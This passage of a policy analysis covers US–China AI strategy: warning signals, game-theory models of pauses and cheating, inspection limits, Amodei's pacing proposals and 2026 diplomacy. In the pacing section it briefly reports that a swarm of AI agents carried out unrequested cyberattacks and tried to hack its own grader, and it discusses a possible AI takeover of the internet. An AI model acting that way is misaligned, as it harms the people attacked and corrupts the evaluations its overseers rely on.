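Private investment makes these choices easier. American companies already spend heavily on frontier AI, and Sullivan and Feldman note that many of the leading laboratories are betting on superintelligence. The government doesn't have to fund the same bet. Its money will usually do more where companies spend too little, such as on security against foreign states and on repairing software that nobody owns. If investors lost confidence and cut their spending sharply, the government would have to decide how much frontier research to fund itself.

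Hedging could still lose the race if World One is real and a few months decide everything, because the money and time spent on resilience might have been enough to win. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies but also looks for "no-regret" steps that would be a sensible start to any of them. A government that takes such steps can put off choosing a strategy only as long as they don't use up resources that one of the strategies would need.

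### Signals that should change the plan

The signals below bear on the growth of a lead, catching up, China's aims, conversion and the cost of accidents.

| Signal | What it suggests | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI research keeps accelerating at the leading company but not at its followers | The lead is growing | Tighten security further and prepare emergency powers |
| The best Chinese models fall more than a year behind on private tests | Catching up is getting harder | Protect the lead and watch for signs of fear in Beijing |
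| Chinese models stay within two months even on private tests | Catching up is easy | Put more money into adoption and exports |
| China produces advanced chips in large numbers | Chip controls are losing their effect | Relax the controls that cost the most sales |
| Beijing stops companies from publishing their best models or pools their chips | The Chinese state is racing | Prepare for World One and talk to Beijing urgently |
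| Someone finds a reliable way to track submarines or mobile missiles | A lead could threaten a nuclear deterrent | Make the American deterrent harder to destroy |
| Costly AI accidents become frequent | Net benefits depend on resilience | Slow deployment in critical systems |

The limits of two months and one year are only suggestions. The lag has to stay beyond either limit for a while to count, since a single release can change it overnight. Some signals also have more than one explanation. For example, a Chinese ban on publishing model weights might mean that Beijing was racing, or that it had become worried about terrorists using the weights.

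One signal should rarely be enough to change the whole strategy. Suppose a government gives a decisive advantage a 20% chance, then sees a signal that is three times as likely if the advantage is decisive as if it isn't. The chance rises to 43%. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 69%, and a third to 87%. With the invented scores in the earlier comparison of three strategies, the sprint becomes the best choice only above 73%, so the government would need all three signals to justify it. But signals are often related. If AI research speeds up, benchmark scores, software output and spending may all rise at once, and a government that counted them as three separate warnings would overreact.

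The strategy would also need someone to collect the information. METR could study Anthropic's data only because the company gave it access. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants AI companies to publish how far they have automated their research, and wants Congress to require more openness about the risks. It also recommends giving CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. By SemiAnalysis' count, companies have delayed or cancelled more than 100 times that amount of cloud business since the chip rule.

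Some preparations have to start before there is a clear warning. If a highly secure data centre takes two years to build and the first clear warning comes one year before the country needs the centre, the government has to start building before the warning comes. The same is true of building power plants and training people to inspect AI systems. Emergency spending and new legal powers can wait for a warning if officials have already drafted them.

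## Can rivals agree on restraint while the prize is uncertain?

A bigger prize makes an agreement between rivals more valuable but harder to keep. If the first state to build superintelligence would dominate its rival, an open race could bring rushed safety work or a preventive attack, so both sides would gain a lot by avoiding the race. But each could also gain a lot by promising restraint and racing in secret.

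Suppose a state that cheats without getting caught gains 2 if the first mover's advantage is small and 20 if it is decisive. If the rival catches the cheat, the agreement collapses into an open race, which leaves the cheat worse off by 5 in the first case and 30 in the second. A state then expects to lose by cheating if the chance of getting caught is above 2 / (2 + 5), or 29%, for the small prize and 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%, for the decisive one. An agreement over the bigger prize needs better monitoring but is still possible. If an open race for the decisive prize left the cheat worse off by only 10, however, the chance of getting caught would have to be above 67%.

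### When a moratorium serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two self-interested states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none.

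Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on σ (sigma), which the paper calls technological uncertainty. If two states are equal and one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance rises from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1,

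where r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival races, a state does better by pausing only when

C > (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equal states.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
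| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |

Both states race below the first threshold and face a coordination game between the two thresholds. When W is 1, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, relative to how much better winning is than losing. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as human extinction therefore has a C of zero and races. One that considers extinction far worse than domination may pause even if its rival doesn't.

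A head start makes a joint pause harder to agree on. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the first row's other values stay the same, the leader would join a pause at any C. The follower would join only if C were above 3.6, more than double the threshold for equals, because a joint pause leaves the odds unchanged and the follower would probably still lose. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which the paper calls "subversion".

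### The assumptions behind the moratorium

In this model, someone still builds superintelligence after a joint pause, and it is certain to be safe. If careful development instead carried a 5% risk, and racing saved correspondingly less time, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

The 15% risk from racing is the paper's assumption, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the model, a racer that takes fewer risks also gains less speed. If racing carried a 5% risk and pausing carried none, the threshold in the first row would be 2.9.

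The paper presents σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its formulas somebody always wins. A higher σ only makes the result depend more on luck, as lower decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The finding that uncertainty favours a pause therefore applies to doubt about who would win. It doesn't show what states would do if superintelligence might be impossible.

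The states also choose only once, and neither can pretend to pause. The paper argues that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C, and cites open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023. But one of its examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Public concern may have grown without changing the value of C that the American government acts on.

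### What could inspectors check?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can schedule deliveries or coordinate a drone swarm, so an inspector can't easily tell civilian from military work. AI is also becoming part of so many businesses and weapons that an inspection close enough to tell them apart would expose unrelated secrets. A visit to a nuclear power plant, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

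This argument is strongest against agreements that ban military AI but allow civilian AI. If a limit applied to every large training run, inspectors wouldn't need to know what each run was for. They would still need access to valuable computers, and the owners would worry about what else the inspectors might see.

| Possible limit | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
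| Number and size of large data centres | Satellite images, power use, cooling and chip sales | Many small sites, or chips rented abroad |
| Computing power used in one training run | Records from the chips and visits to the site | Better algorithms, or a run split into parts |
| Use of AI in AI research | Staff interviews, research logs and permanent observers | Gradual automation, or work in a secret laboratory |
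| Human control of military AI | Procedures and exercises | Software that an army changes after the visit |

Large data centres are the easiest to check because they are hard to hide. Counting chips gives a rough upper bound on how much AI a country can train or run, but it does not show what the chips are doing. The third limit would do the most to prevent an intelligence explosion, but checking it would require the most access.

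Vaynman and Volpe focus on making military AI recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to use distinct hardware, digital markers or particular safety procedures. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets or to get government help with the cost of complying.

Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, and that companies will continue to make most breakthroughs in public. A cartel suits those conditions, but it would do much less about a civilian data centre where AI was secretly improving itself, because nothing there would have to be labelled military until it was too late.

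### Slowing the loop

Limiting the speed of AI research would directly slow the process most likely to turn a short lead into a decisive one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

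Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then coordinate safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law impedes this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models became critically dangerous.

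The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Under one proposal, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

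According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. That lead may be short. If it is seven months and each wait delays the next model by 75 days, three waits would use it up unless China also slowed down. The waits might use up less of the lead, since people could keep working during them, but a long slowdown would still need Chinese cooperation.

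### Is a Chinese lead the greater danger?

Amodei expects Chinese projects to take safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects stayed safe, he writes, a lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard calls the case for this danger "more asserted than demonstrated" and notes that drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers.

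The evidence on turning an AI lead into power supports much of this criticism. A lead in AI would not by itself disarm the United States, and China's strength in drones comes largely from its factories. Amodei's warning is more plausible for a democracy with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI would obey the Chinese state. This is only partly fair, because Amodei's first worry is that AI might not obey it.

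Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would benefit China. This objection is strongest if the United States slows down alone and the first mover gains a decisive advantage. It is weaker if the advantage is brief, because China would then gain little from a few extra months.

Other critics distrust those calling for restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests.

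Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. Freezing every company at its present level would preserve Anthropic's lead. Requiring a company to wait whenever it built a much stronger model would usually restrict the leader first, though small companies might still find it harder to pay for evaluators and audits. Amodei could have commercial motives and still be right about the danger, so governments should have people outside the industry write and enforce the rules.

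The Trump administration has so far chosen voluntary measures. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

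### Making second place less costly

In the September essay, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. This makes Washington more likely to accept the plan but Beijing less likely to. In the moratorium model, the follower needs more persuading than the leader, and an offer to stay behind indefinitely gives it little reason to agree.

Sharing the benefits of AI could help by lowering W. In the example where the follower had a 12% chance of winning, it joined a pause if C was above 3.6. Cutting W from 1 to 0.3 lowers that threshold to about 0.4. In the model, though, the loser gains without the winner giving anything up, which is realistic for a new medicine that both countries can use but not for sales that one country gives up to the other.

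Income, medical discoveries and access to models are easier to share than military dominance. If the advantage is decisive, though, the winner could stop sharing once it no longer needed the loser's cooperation. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well and neither side has much reason to break the deal. Sharing should therefore begin before anyone wins. The follower would also want to keep its nuclear deterrent, so that its safety didn't depend on the winner's goodwill.

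Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions more than words. He also advises a leader with an insecure rival not to exaggerate AI's military potential. American officials do nearly the opposite when they describe AI as a race only one country can win.

### An agreement for both possibilities

Two governments that disagree about the prize could still sign a useful agreement if its limits began only when AI research passed a certain speed. A government that doubts there will be an intelligence explosion would expect the limits never to apply, so it would give up little by signing, and one that expects an explosion would get protection in the case it fears most.

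The trigger is hard to measure, as METR found even with a cooperative company. A state approaching the limit would also have a strong incentive to hide its progress. The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing on several rough indicators, any one of which would prompt closer inspection rather than an immediate halt.

Rivals could start with steps that are easy to stop, such as warning each other about accidents and exchanging methods for testing models. Next they could declare their large data centres, then admit observers, and finally accept limits on the pace of AI development that lapse unless both sides renew them. If one side cheated early on, the other could withdraw without having lost much.

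How much a rival that kept the agreement would lose to one that cheated depends on the time between inspections. With a visit every three months, a cheat could work undetected for up to three months. That might matter little if leads are short-lived, but a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Inspections would have to become more frequent as research accelerated, and eventually only permanent observers would be quick enough.

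Even reversible steps can have permanent effects. An inspector cannot unlearn a technical secret, and a leader that has slowed down may not regain its position. An agreement that either side can leave overnight also gives little reassurance in a race that a few weeks could decide. A notice period during which inspections continue would help, provided the state that wanted to leave still let the inspectors in. The threat of sabotage might deter it from expelling them, but would also bring back the danger of escalation.

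### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken a few of the early steps. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held talks on AI in September, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua called the exchanges in that month's economic and trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

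Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the White House said the two governments had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. It was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, but Xi said AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

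In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release. Yet Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

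The promise makes sense for both states whether or not the first mover gains a decisive advantage, because neither wants software to start a war. But it restricts how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. It would also be hard to verify, and a state could technically comply by giving an officer ten seconds to approve a machine's plan.

The two leaders remain far apart on broader rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls are unresolved. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

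Xi's position could reflect real concern about safety, or a follower's interest in slowing the leader. China could show it is serious by opening some of its own data centres to inspection, and the United States could do so by accepting a limit that might reduce its lead. Neither step is among the announced results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Choices for countries that will not be first

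Most countries have no realistic chance of building superintelligence first. They can ally with a leader, work together to build their own AI, or press the leaders to accept limits.

Aligning with the leading country could give an ally access to the best models and some military protection. But if the first mover gains a decisive advantage, its allies would depend on its promises much as a defeated rival would. Allies should therefore bargain early, while the leader still needs their chip-making equipment, electricity or markets. If leads are brief, an exclusive alliance is less attractive because a country could use cheaper models from several suppliers. Roytburg notes that China is already courting other governments with open-source AI.

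A joint project would let several middle-sized countries pool money, chips and researchers. Staying within a year of the frontier might be enough if followers catch up quickly, and would make the members less dependent on the United States and China. If the first mover gains a decisive advantage, third place may be worth little, and another competitor could make the race more dangerous. The countries could instead work together on testing, software repair and defence against cyberattacks, which would not add a competitor.

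Allies could also join an American-led project and try to restrain it from within. Mueller suggests that a multinational group without China might still reassure China if Chinese leaders expected the other members to moderate American behaviour. These members would need real power, such as a vote on when to deploy a new model, because China would have little reason to trust them if they could only give advice.

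Efforts to limit AI have produced institutions but few constraints. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Countries that buy a lot of AI could go further by allowing only companies that accept outside evaluators to sell in their markets. For example, if a company would lose 2% of its revenue by complying and 10% by leaving those markets, it would probably comply. But if it expected superintelligence to be worth many times its current revenue, it might leave.

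Countries without a frontier AI project could also supply inspectors. Their engineers have less use for American or Chinese secrets than engineers from the rival superpower do, although either government might still fear a leak. To be credible, these countries would have to train enough specialists before the superpowers asked for them.
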